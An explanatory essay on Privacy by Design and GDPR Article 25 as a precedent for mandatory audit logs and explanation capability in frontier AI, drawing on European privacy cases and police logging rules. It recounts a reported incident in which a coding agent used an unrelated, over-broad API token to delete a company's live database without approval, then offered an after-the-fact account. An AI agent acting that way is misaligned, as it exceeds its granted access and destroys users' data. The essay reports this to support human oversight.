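# Privacy by Design as a precedent for requiring logs and explanations in frontier AI

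## Privacy by Design and the proposal to build logs and explanations into AI

Privacy by Design is the idea that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start, rather than add it after a complaint or a leak. Computer scientists and privacy regulators developed it from the 1980s onwards, and in 2016 the European Union made a version of it a legal duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. Similarly, people who work on AI governance now want developers to build in reliable records of what their systems do, and a way to find out why, before anyone uses those systems. The GDPR is a natural precedent for such a rule because it regulates how organisations design their systems as well as the harm those systems cause.

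### From privacy-enhancing technologies to the GDPR

Architects and builders used the phrase "privacy by design" in the 1960s when they wrote about privacy in housing (Dewitte 2023, *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*). Its present meaning has its roots in cryptography. In the early 1980s, David Chaum published designs for anonymous communication and untraceable electronic payments. Until then, computer security had mostly meant defending a system's owner against outsiders and misbehaving users. Researchers who followed Chaum began to treat the owner's design choices as a possible source of harm.

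The policy history usually starts in 1995, when the Dutch data protection authority (the national privacy regulator), the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario produced the report *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity*. Some writers credit it with the first use of the term "privacy-enhancing technologies". Dewitte is more cautious because the techniques were already more than a decade old and the report dealt only with ways of separating a person's identity from their use of a system.

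Ann Cavoukian, who had worked on the report as a deputy commissioner in Ontario and later led the office, turned this technical programme into a general policy. The seven "foundational principles" that Cavoukian (2009) published ask organisations to:

1. prevent privacy harms instead of remedying them;
2. make privacy the default setting;
3. embed it in the design of systems and business practices;
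4. keep full functionality, so that privacy does not come at the expense of other aims;
5. protect data through their whole life cycle;
6. keep practices visible and open to independent verification;
7. respect the interests of the user.

In a companion guide, also called *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian wrote that all this should happen before the system collects any information. The sixth principle comes closest to what people now ask of AI developers, since outsiders can verify only the parts of a system that are open to inspection.

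Regulators took up the idea quickly. In 2010 the international conference of privacy commissioners unanimously recognised Privacy by Design as "an essential component of fundamental privacy protection". The commissioners of Canada, Berlin, New Zealand, the Czech Republic and Estonia co-sponsored the resolution. Cavoukian's primer, *Privacy by Design*, records that it also invited regulators to work the principles into legislation in their own jurisdictions. Germany's federal data protection act already required organisations to design information systems to process as little personal data as possible.

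The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 25 gives the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, a duty of "data protection by design and by default". Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, traces the article to the policy debate around Privacy by Design but warns that the two do not fully coincide. Privacy by Design is a policy idea with seven broad aims, while data protection by design and by default is a legal obligation with its own conditions and limits.

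### What a log records and what only an explanation can supply

In April 2026, an AI agent doing routine programming for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live customer database. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act for its user by searching files, running code, using login keys and calling outside services. PocketOS's agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts that the agent was working in a staging environment (a test version of the software) when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an API token, a short code that works as a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data.

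Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental firms could not access bookings and customer records. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which contains the name of the operation, "volumeDelete", and the identifier of the storage volume. The token that authorised it had account-wide scope, the broadest access that Railway grants. An investigator could use a record like this, with a time attached, to establish what happened, when, and under whose authority. But nothing in the printed command marks the sender as an AI agent, and Railway's system handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from a person at a keyboard or an automated script.

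An audit log is an automatic record of a system's events that is complete and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. An ordinary log contains whatever the system was set up to record, often for the convenience of its own engineers. Tallam (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, arguing that an audit record is evidence and that its designer should have auditors, regulators and incident investigators in mind from the beginning.

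*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to settle: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so the auditor cannot tell what the agent did. The PocketOS command does show what happened. Context is harder to establish because the credential problem and the search for a token took place in the agent's working session, which Railway could not see.

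Designers need to know which rules an auditor will check before they decide what to log. Suppose a rule forbids agents from running destructive commands without the user's approval. Nian and colleagues show that an audit of such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If designers did not include approvals in the log, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds. No one can go back and recover information that the system never recorded, which is the best technical argument for acting at the design stage.

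The last of the five questions, trustworthiness, depends on protection against tampering. At the lowest level of the scale proposed by Nian and colleagues, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At higher levels, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. At the highest level, digital signatures let a third party verify the record without relying on the company that kept it.

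None of this explains why the agent sent the command. When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment, and then listed the rules it had broken. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the reply at length. The model produced this apparent confession afterwards, in answer to an upset user. Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The reply may be accurate, but nothing in it shows that it is.

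The remedy depends on the reason. If the model misjudged how far the command would reach, narrower tokens and a delay before deletion would deal with most of the danger. If the model tends to override its instructions whenever a task stalls, the fault lies in the model and will recur with other tools and customers. The log is consistent with both accounts, so telling them apart takes an explanation capability, a built-in way to find out why a system produced an output or took an action. One candidate is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace written before the deletion would be better evidence than an apology written afterwards, though research has found that traces do not always match the reasoning that drives a model.

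Transparency and auditability are also distinct from these terms. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. If PocketOS had read in Railway's documentation that one token could erase a live database at once, that would have been transparency, but an investigator would have learned nothing from it about the events of 24 April. A system is auditable if it can be independently and systematically evaluated against standards fixed in advance. Verma and colleagues stress that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both help. For example, an auditor could establish from good records that the PocketOS agent broke its approval rule without knowing why it did so.

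### The proposal

The proposal is a law that would require developers to build both an audit log and an explanation capability into a frontier system before deploying it. A frontier system runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the closest current statement of the idea, but it is non-binding guidance. It recommends that developers of agents build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Under a separate principle, legibility, it recommends that they build interfaces that make the agent's plans and choices comprehensible to a reviewer. The EU AI Act has binding rules on logging, but they cover high-risk systems, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

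The logging half of the proposal is closer to ready than the explanation half. Nian and colleagues had software check each action before an agent carried it out and write a tamper-evident record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious objection to logging. There is no comparable figure for explanation. The Singapore document reports a growing consensus among researchers that conventional explanation methods have limits when applied to agents, which act over many steps.

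It is also unclear who "the developer" is. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic made the model, another company made the agent, Railway ran the database, and PocketOS combined them. A duty on the model's developer alone would leave out records that only the others hold. Under the Singapore guidance, agent developers build the logging, and deployers, the organisations that use the agent, configure it for their own setting. A statute would have to divide these duties more precisely, because otherwise each company would have reason to blame another.

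### Two kinds of precedent

Privacy law could support this proposal in two ways, which advocates can easily confuse. The weaker argument is that privacy law shows such a law is possible. With the GDPR, a large jurisdiction enacted a design-stage duty, meaning one that applies while engineers plan and build a system, and attached fines to it. This refutes any objection that legislators cannot regulate engineering decisions, or that no government would impose duties on software before it has hurt anyone.

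The stronger claim is a prediction that a duty to build in logs and explanations will produce results similar to those of the privacy duty. The GDPR's text and adoption cannot establish this, because a law can be a legislative achievement without working. Bygrave called the provisions of Article 25 among the most innovative and ambitious in the new regime, but in the same paper he predicted that they would have little influence on how engineers develop systems. He cited unclear methods, poor communication with engineers and weak incentives. A prediction about AI needs evidence of what companies and regulators did after May 2018, and reasons to expect AI developers to respond in the same way.

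Laid out in full, the predictive argument has five premises.

1. *A design-stage duty changes what engineers build.* Behind Article 25, as Bygrave describes it, lies the belief that the architecture of a system can shape conduct more effectively than legislation or contract alone. The worry is that companies will instead write documents about the systems they were going to build anyway. Good evidence for this premise would be a product that changed because of the duty.

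2. *Assessment before launch catches problems.* The GDPR requires an impact assessment, a written assessment of risks, before high-risk processing of personal data begins. For that to help, the assessor has to find the fault in time and the company has to act on it. Agents make the first part difficult. A reviewer of the PocketOS arrangement would have had to foresee a stray token, a test task that could reach live data, and a deletion command with no delay, all at once.

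3. *A regulator can tell whether a developer has met the duty.* Cavoukian offered the seven principles as a reference framework from which others might develop detailed criteria for audits, so they were never a specification. Critics say the same of the statute: Ari Waldman, a legal scholar whom Dewitte quotes, finds Article 25 so vague as to be meaningless. For AI agents, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding condition. The rule, the scope of the check, the records and the method of decision must all be fixed beforehand, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. Standards bodies were still drafting the relevant logging standards in October 2026.

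4. *Sanctions deter.* A fine changes behaviour only if a company expects to pay it and expects it to cost more than compliance. It also has to attach to the design failure itself. A large penalty for some other breach gives engineers little reason to rethink a system's architecture.

5. *The conditions behind the privacy results also hold for frontier AI.* Privacy engineers had tools to hand: Chaum's first paper on untraceable mail came out 35 years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Logging is in a similar position, since fingerprints and digital signatures are established techniques. Explanation is not. The two duties also pull in different directions, because Privacy by Design generally tells engineers to collect less data and an audit log has them collect more, including whatever users typed.

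Some failures would do more damage than others. Legislators can raise fines that are too low, but higher fines will not help if regulators cannot recognise a breach, because no company will expect to pay them. And if frontier AI differs too much from the systems that privacy law governs, neither the successes nor the failures of privacy law would show whether an AI law will work.

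## Logging duties already in privacy law: a Finnish hospital and European police databases

Privacy law already requires some organisations to keep logs. These duties are narrower than the proposal for frontier AI, since they mostly concern who looked at a person's data and when. But they are much closer to that proposal than a general duty to design systems well, and some are old enough to have a track record. A Finnish hospital rebuilt its patient register in 1998 because nobody could find out who had read a file. Since 2018, EU law has listed the events that police databases must record.

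### A patient file with no list of readers

The leading case is *I v. Finland* (2008), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The applicant, whose name the court withheld, worked as a nurse in a public hospital's eye clinic between 1989 and 1994. She had HIV and had been a patient at the same hospital's infectious diseases clinic since 1987. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. Hospital staff then had free access to the patient register, which listed patients' diagnoses and the names of their doctors.

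That summer she confided in her doctor. The hospital restricted each clinic's records to the clinic's own staff and entered her in the register under a false name. These measures protected her from then on, but they could not show who had already looked at her records.

In November 1996 she asked the County Administrative Board, a regional state authority, to find out who had opened her file. The director of the hospital's archives replied that this was impossible. The register showed only a file's five most recent consultations, and it identified the working unit but not the person. Even this information disappeared once the file went back to the archives.

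The people she named denied any wrongdoing, and there was no record to check their denials against. The board therefore decided in October 1997 that it could not rule on whether an outsider had seen her data. In the terms Nian and colleagues use for audits of AI agents, the record was insufficient to tell. The board told the hospital that its system should record every consultation, so that an individual could be held responsible for a leak. By March 1998, the register could identify anyone who had opened a patient's record.

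She sued the district health authority in 2000. The District Court rejected the claim because it found no firm evidence that anyone had unlawfully consulted her file. In 2002 the Court of Appeal found her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks reliable and credible, but it too found no firm evidence of unlawful access. It ordered her to pay the health authority's legal expenses, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. Both courts left her to prove her case, and she lost because the hospital had never kept a list of who read her file, which would have been the best proof.

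The Strasbourg court unanimously found that Finland had violated Article 8 of the convention, the right to respect for private life. In paragraph 44, the court held that putting the burden of proof on the nurse overlooked the hospital's deficient record keeping, and that she would have been in a better position in the Finnish courts if the hospital had either limited access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened her file. The judges considered it decisive that the system breached section 26 of Finland's Personal Files Act of 1987, which required whoever held personal data to secure it against unlawful use.

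The court held in paragraph 47 that a right to claim compensation after a leak was not enough, and that Finland owed her "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access" in the first place.

Paragraph 47 is about prevention, whereas paragraph 44 treats a log as one of two controls that would have helped. A log does not stop anyone from opening a file, although it may deter staff who know it exists. The Finnish government had argued that no hospital could verify each request in advance, because doctors often need records immediately. A log is most useful in that situation, since it lets people work without delay and leaves evidence if they abuse their access. But the court did not hold that every hospital must keep a log, and it did not find that a colleague had read the file.

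Finland had to pay her €33,771.80: €5,771.80 for the legal costs she had been ordered to reimburse, €8,000 for non-financial harm and €20,000 for her own costs. The court refused her claims for lost earnings, a loss on the sale of her home and the €446.79 she had spent on a private detective to look for evidence, because it saw no sufficient causal link between those losses and the violation. The award was a weak deterrent, since it came from the state rather than the hospital's budget, 16 years after she first became suspicious.

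The case also shows that a general duty may achieve little without detail. The 1987 act already obliged the hospital to secure its data, and the government had warned in the notes to its bill that legal provisions alone would not guarantee privacy. The government conceded in Strasbourg that Finnish law had no detailed provisions on keeping access logs. The hospital went without an adequate log for about a decade after the act, and changed its register only when an authority told it what to record.

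### How far the human right extends

Bygrave reads the judgment as an early form of data protection by design and by default. The court required Finland to protect patients through how the hospital set up its systems, as well as through legal rights, though it did not use the phrases "data protection by design and by default" or "privacy by design". Bygrave thinks the case effectively makes protection by design part of a state's duties under Article 8, at least for the confidentiality of health data.

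Rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention on Human Rights have the same meaning and scope, although EU law may go further. Bygrave therefore argues that data protection by design has a place in the Charter too, at least for health data. If so, courts might interpret Article 25 of the GDPR more strictly than they would ordinary legislation. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled directly on the point when Bygrave wrote in 2017.

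It is less certain how much of this would apply to other data, because the Strasbourg judges put great weight on the sensitivity of medical records, especially HIV status. Bygrave sees little reason to deny similar protection to other sensitive data, or even to ordinary data whose use could easily lead to unfair discrimination. He would also extend the reasoning beyond confidentiality, for example to limits on how much data an organisation collects.

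There are two larger obstacles to applying the judgment to frontier AI. First, the convention binds states, not AI developers. Finland was responsible because the hospital was public. The court accepts that a state may have to protect people from one another, but a claim would still be against the state for failing to act. Second, Article 8 protects private life. A patient whose medical file an AI agent had opened could rely on *I v. Finland* fairly directly, but a car rental firm that lost its bookings, as customers of PocketOS did, would have a much harder time. The judgment supports logging access to sensitive personal data, but is only an analogy for logging everything an agent does.

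### The logging rule for police databases

The EU adopted the Law Enforcement Directive on 27 April 2016, the same day as the GDPR. It governs the personal data that police and other authorities use to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime. Unlike the GDPR, which is a regulation, the directive works through national laws that each member state passes. Its Article 20 sets out a general duty of data protection by design, which the GDPR places in Article 25. The directive's own Article 25 deals only with logs.

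Article 25, in the directive's chapter *Controller and processor*, requires automated systems to log at least six operations: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure (including transfers), combination and erasure. For consultation and disclosure, it must be possible to establish from the logs:

- the justification for the operation;
- its date and time;
- as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

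The Finnish hospital's register would have failed this test, since it recorded only the reader's working unit and soon lost even that. Oddly, the test requires the reader's identity, which the nurse needed most, only "as far as possible", but requires the justification without that qualification.

Legislators could write such a short list because a database does only a few things with a record. The list also makes the duty easy to inspect. An official can open a file, change it, pass it on, and then check the log for three new entries, without having to judge whether the system's design is "appropriate". This is good evidence for the premise that a regulator can recognise a breach, as long as the legislator names the events.

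However, Article 25 does not specify how long a police force must keep its logs, although short retention was half of the problem in Finland. It also does not require the chained entries or digital signatures that would let an outsider detect tampering. A force could therefore meet the wording of the article with records that fall short of an audit log, unless national law or the directive's general security duties require more.

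Article 25 is stricter about how logs may be used. Police may use them only for checking that processing was lawful, monitoring themselves, protecting the integrity and security of the data, and criminal proceedings. They must give the logs to the data protection authority on request. The restriction on use makes sense because a log of searches shows what each officer has been doing and whom the police are interested in. Without the restriction, a record made for accountability could be used to manage staff or gather intelligence.

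Another Finnish hospital case shows the risk of logging too much. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023) describes how the Northern Savonia Hospital District gave employees portable devices that recorded their location by default. The Finnish authority found the collection unnecessary and ordered the district to delete the location logs. A duty to keep records therefore has to specify which records and for what purpose, or it will conflict with other parts of privacy law.

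### Ten years for older systems

National laws under the directive applied from 6 May 2018, but many police databases were older than that. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a member state could give systems set up before 6 May 2016 until 6 May 2023 to meet the logging requirement if converting them sooner would take disproportionate effort. If that deadline would cause serious difficulties for a particular system, the state could extend it to 6 May 2026 at the latest, after explaining its reasons to the European Commission. Some databases could therefore run without the required logs for ten years after the directive entered into force. The article on deadlines allows this extra time only for the logging rule.

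The five months in Finland contrast sharply with the period the EU allowed, but neither shows how much work retrofitting takes. The hospital changed one register after an authority had criticised it, while EU legislators set final deadlines for all old police systems in every member state. The concession does show that governments expected logging to be hard to add to systems that had not been designed for it. A log added late also misses everything that happened before it. The hospital's new register could identify anyone who opened a file after March 1998, but it couldn't help a nurse who wanted to know about access in 1992.

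Ten years would span many generations of frontier models, so a law could apply to each new model from its release. The older systems that would need changing are the databases and cloud services on which AI agents act. If a law required services like Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, to record that a request came from an agent, and which one, many companies would have to alter software that they built for human users, much as police forces had to retrofit their systems. A duty on AI developers alone would not require them to do so.

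Evidence on how well police forces complied is general and rather discouraging. The Commission's first report on the directive, published in July 2022, praised the common standard of protection but regretted that member states had written the directive into national law unevenly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes impact of Data Protection Law Enforcement Directive*. *Evaluation of EU's Law Enforcement Directive shows implementation still fragmented and insufficient* (2026) summarises a study of five member states by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2026), presented preliminary findings in May and promised a full report later in the year.

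The member states are more positive. In the Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025), they call the directive successful and credit it with better security and accountability among police authorities. All these judgements concern the directive as a whole, so they do not establish how many databases had proper logs by May 2023 or how many needed the additional three years.

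A list from the Council of the European Union gives some indirect evidence about the burden of logging. It names the duties that police and other authorities sometimes find particularly burdensome: keeping a register of their processing activities, preparing impact assessments, and answering people who ask to see their data. Logging is not on the list, even though the governments in the Council are responsible for the forces that run these databases and had every reason to complain. Perhaps automatic logging, once installed, is less work than paperwork that staff must write by hand. But some of the extensions had not yet expired, and a force that has not converted its old system would not yet have felt much of the burden.

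Even good logs need someone to examine them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reported that most authorities still lack the money and staff to supervise police use of data. The work requires knowledge of the law, the technology and police operations. Data protection officers, who advise police forces from within, may also have too little access to operational information to be effective. An authority sees the logs only if it asks for them, so when inspectors are scarce, compliance with even a clear and verifiable rule can go largely unchecked. A law on AI logs would face the same problem, and the records would be far longer and harder to interpret.

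### The UK drops the officer's reason

The UK wrote the directive's logging rule into section 62 of its Data Protection Act 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. In 2025 Parliament removed one field from the required logs. Forbes Solicitors' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that section 82 of the new act frees police and other law enforcement bodies from having to log why they looked at personal data or passed it on. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), the change starts two months after Royal Assent, which means August 2025.

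The government presented the act's changes to police data law partly as a simplification. The guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, on Northern Ireland's official business information site, says some of them allow law enforcement bodies to work more efficiently. The efficiency argument is easy to follow for the field that records the reason for a search. A computer can record the time and the user's account automatically, but usually only the officer knows the reason, so the officer has to enter it. An officer may run many searches in a shift, almost all of them proper.

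The field may also be a poor way to catch the few improper searches, because someone who looks up a former partner on a police database is unlikely to give that as the reason. On this view, every honest officer spends some time filling in a field that catches hardly anyone.

Arguably, even a false reason is useful, because an investigator can test it. If an officer's entry refers to a burglary, the investigator can check whether the burglary happened, whether the officer was working on it, and whether the person searched for was connected to it. Without the entry, the officer can wait to see what the investigator knows and then give an explanation that fits. A reason written beforehand is valuable mainly because the officer cannot change it later.

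The remaining fields still serve much of the logs' purpose. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published guidance for police on the act, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Its separate guidance on logging says the logs' purposes include detecting inappropriate access and verifying that processing is lawful. An investigator can do both by comparing the time of a search and the officer's identity with duty rosters and case files. The same information would have been enough for the Finnish nurse, who needed a name so that the hospital could ask that person for a reason. Without the justification field, officers no longer explain every search, so investigators must reconstruct the reasons for the suspicious ones.

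The Commission does not seem to have considered the change serious enough to end its decision that UK law protects police data adequately. That decision lets European forces send data to the UK without further safeguards. By October 2025 the Commission had drafted a renewal, and the EDPB issued an opinion on the draft.

The efficiency argument against requiring logs to record "why" as well as "what" applies only partly to AI agents, so it does not rule out the explanation half of the AI proposal. An agent can write a reason for each action almost instantly, so requiring one takes up no officer's time. But the doubt about honesty gets worse. An investigator can interview an officer and compare the answers with the officer's duties and private life. An agent's stated reason may not match the process that led to its action, even when nothing resembling a lie is involved.

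A justification also differs from an explanation. The directive requires a record of what entitled an officer to look at a file, such as a case under investigation. An explanation capability has to reveal what caused a system to act. A log of the PocketOS agent could have contained a sound justification, "fixing a credential problem in the test environment", and an investigator would still not know why the agent deleted a storage volume. For AI systems, a justification field would be easy to add and would help catch actions outside the assigned task, but it would not provide the explanation capability that the proposal also requires.

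### Rome's parking meters

Outside policing, Rome had no such list of what to record when it modernised its parking meters in 2018. The new meters collected drivers' licence plate numbers. Atac, the city's transport company, ran the system, and Flowbird Italia supplied part of the equipment. According to Enforcement Tracker's *Roma Capitale*, an entry in a public database of GDPR fines, the system collected data on 8.6 million stops between June 2018 and November 2019. Parking inspectors could consult the data through an app.

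After a driver complained, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, investigated. It found that officials could have checked any plate, in bulk and repeatedly, and so learned where a person usually parked and what their habits were. Some data also travelled through insecure channels. The city had not told drivers how it used their data, given Atac proper instructions or set limits on how long to keep the records.

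The authority fined the city €800,000 on 22 July 2021. Enforcement Tracker also records fines of €400,000 for Atac and €30,000 for Flowbird. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the authority ordered the city to introduce system logs, to monitor them, and to set and respect storage periods.

The decision against the city rests on six articles of the GDPR, including Article 25 and those on transparency, security and contracts with suppliers. The authority also took account of the volume of data and of earlier penalties, so the €800,000 fine was not for missing logs alone. The order is more informative than the fine because it names a specific protective measure, and Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that most authorities are reluctant to say what an appropriate one would be. The authority issued the order three years after the meters came into use.

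A police force setting up a licence plate database in the summer of 2018 could find its duty to log each consultation stated in Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Rome's engineers had to infer a similar duty from general wording, and the city learned what the regulator expected from a penalty. For AI agents, a legislator could follow the police model by listing what must be logged, including every tool call, every approval and the agent's identity. This list would need revision more often than the directive's list of six operations, because agents keep gaining new ways to act. The order to monitor the logs would also be worth copying, because Article 25 allows police to use their logs for self-monitoring but does not itself require anyone to read them.

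## Article 25 of the GDPR: what it demands and whom it binds

The first paragraph of Article 25, from which Rome's engineers should have inferred a duty to keep logs, is a single sentence of more than 100 words. It requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the GDPR's principles into practice. The only measure it names is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Two shorter paragraphs cover default settings and certification, and none of the three mentions logs.

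### The general duty

The principles are mainly those in Article 5 of the GDPR. Among other things, a controller needs a lawful reason to use personal data, may collect no more than it needs, and must keep the data accurate and secure and delete them when they are no longer needed. Bygrave stresses that the duty covers business practices as well as software. Michelakaki and Barros Vale describe a Hungarian case in which someone opened an employee's email account while he was off sick. The missing measure was a set of staff rules on email accounts.

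Article 25 names pseudonymisation only as an example of a suitable measure. Partly for that reason, a Munich court held in 2020 that a social network could insist on real names. Germany's Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the ruling in 2022, but it relied on a balance of fundamental rights and a German law on online services.

Whether a measure is appropriate depends on the state of the art, its cost, the nature and context of the processing, and the risks to people's rights. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) are the main official guide to these factors.

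The state of the art is the protective technology available on the market, so the duty grows as technology improves. Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, kept patient records on a server without a firewall. A hacker blackmailed the company, and about 15,000 patients later received threats too. The Finnish authority readily found that Vastaamo's security was out of date. But the same factor limits the duty, because a controller cannot install a safeguard that does not yet exist. If a law on explanation capability used this wording, it would require little of AI developers at first and more as research advanced.

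Cost has carried less weight than the text of Article 25 might suggest. The Italian authority rejected Bologna airport's argument that encrypting whistleblowers' data would be too expensive. According to the EDPB, a controller that cannot afford adequate protection still has to provide it. It is also unclear how to calculate the cost. In an essay in *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it?* (Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues, 2026), a collection of proposed amendments to the GDPR, Dewitte asks whether a controller should count everything it spends on a measure or first subtract what it gains from it.

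Article 25 requires a controller to consider the context and risks of its own data processing. During the pandemic, a Polish waste company held a list of addresses where people were quarantined. It had guarded against theft with alarms, encryption, confidentiality agreements and staff training, but the list still reached people who had no right to see it. The Polish authority found that the company had overlooked the obvious danger that an employee with access to the list might leave a printout on a desk or share a photograph of it.

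The duty applies both when the controller decides on the means of processing and during the processing itself. In his 2026 essay, Dewitte would also apply it earlier, when the controller decides on the purposes of the processing, because that choice can create some of the most serious risks. Because the duty applies during processing, it is a continuing one. Otavamedia, a Finnish publisher, had an email channel for people who wanted to see or erase their data, but a technical fault left some requests unanswered over seven months. The Finnish authority found a breach of Article 25 because the company had not regularly checked that the channel worked.

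Otavamedia's channel also failed the requirement that measures be effective, which the EDPB treats as central to the duty. A controller has to show that its measures work, either with figures or by explaining why it chose them, and a policy it has not put into practice is not enough.

### Two universities and their exam software

The IT University of Copenhagen and an Italian university both used software to monitor students during remote exams. The Danish authority approved of Copenhagen's system, while the Italian authority found that the Italian university's system breached Article 25. Copenhagen had searched the market for the least intrusive product, recorded students only during the exam, encrypted the recordings and kept them for 21 days. The Italian university's software also captured details such as which applications a student had open, and its storage period was five years, plus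 twelve months after the end of any legal dispute.

A specific rule might require universities to delete exam recordings within 30 days. An inspector could check one setting, and both universities would have known in advance whether they complied. Article 25 sets no such limit, so each authority had to weigh the storage period together with everything else about the system. A third university that wanted to keep its recordings for six months could not be sure from these two decisions whether it would comply. However, a university could follow the 30-day rule and still buy the most intrusive product available. A qualified duty covers problems the legislator did not foresee, but it leaves controllers less certain about what they must do.

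### Default settings and certificates

Paragraph 2 is stricter. By default, a controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits the amount of data, what the controller does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A system may not open personal data to an unlimited number of people unless the person concerned takes some action. For example, a social media profile that is public until its owner changes a setting would break this rule.

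Article 25(2), the default rule, does not mention cost or the state of the art, and Bygrave reads the duty as apparently unqualified. He sees it as demanding a result, data that are "lean and locked up", whereas paragraph 1 is largely about process. Dewitte would repeal paragraph 2 because he thinks other articles already limit controllers to the data they need. Even if he is right about the overlap, compliance with the default rule is much easier to check, because an official can open a new account and look at its settings.

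Under paragraph 3, a controller may use an approved certificate as one element in demonstrating compliance, but the certificate alone is not sufficient proof. Technical standards provide further detail. The European Commission requested a standard on data protection by design in January 2015, and the European standards body released it in 2022. Dewitte notes in his history that it is addressed to manufacturers and service providers. The International Organization for Standardization published 30 requirements for consumer products in 2023, but a product can meet them all and still break the GDPR.

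### Controllers and the people who design their systems

Article 25 binds only controllers. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, adds that producers of products, services and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, face indirect pressure because controllers may use only those that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate measures. Bygrave infers that the legislators expected controllers to pass the duty on to their processors and to the developers of their technology.

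The European Parliament wanted a broader and tougher article. Bygrave's comparison of the drafts shows that Parliament lost on almost every point to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

| | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Controllers | Controllers and processors | Controllers | Controllers |
| Cost as a factor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
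| Pseudonymisation and data minimisation as examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certificates as evidence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Role in public purchasing | None | A condition of tenders | None in the article | A recommendation in recital 78 |

The clause on public purchasing might have mattered most to suppliers. A software company that wanted government contracts would have had to build data protection into its software to compete, whether or not it counted as a controller. Dewitte thinks the clause would have made strong safeguards a routine part of tender specifications.

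A Belgian case shows the difficulty with the final version. The finance ministry ran an online library of tax documents that anyone could consult freely. After the library moved in 2018, readers had to create a Microsoft account. The ministry argued that Microsoft had made the login compulsory on its own initiative. The Belgian authority held the ministry responsible because it had determined the means of processing by choosing Microsoft's service. This is a sensible reading of the law, and it gives public bodies a reason to choose their suppliers carefully. But the company that designed the login had no duty under Article 25 towards the people who had to use it.

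In the collection by Kloza and colleagues, Dewitte describes how software services are now commonly assembled from other companies' components for tasks such as logging in, payment, storage and advertising. The controller at the end of the chain is often a small customer of a large supplier and can hardly demand a redesign. The Article 25 duty also starts when a controller decides how to process data, and by then the manufacturer may have finished the product. Bygrave adds that the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which write basic technical standards for the internet, could scarcely count as controllers, although their decisions affect the daily processing of huge amounts of personal data.

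The PocketOS deletion would raise the same problem if the GDPR governed that database. The car rental firms would probably be the controllers of their customers' bookings, and PocketOS their processor. The developers of the coding agent and its underlying model made the most important design decisions, but Article 25 would not require them to build either product differently just because a customer connected it to personal data.

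Dewitte considers three ways around the gap and finds none adequate. Courts could interpret "controller" more broadly, but Michal Bobek, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, warned in an earlier case that if everyone is responsible, no one will be. Controllers could negotiate better contracts, but many lack the bargaining power. The third option is to rely on other EU laws that bind manufacturers. Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio equipment have had to build in privacy safeguards, and the Cyber Resilience Act will impose security duties on a much wider range of digital products. But these laws are mainly about security, so a secure product that collects far too much data might satisfy most of their requirements.

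He therefore proposes a new Article 25a, which would require manufacturers, including software makers, to design products so that controllers and processors can comply with the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had already suggested a separate duty for designers and manufacturers in 2011. The AI proposal already places its requirements on the developer, and experience with privacy regulation supports that choice.

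### Too vague for engineers?

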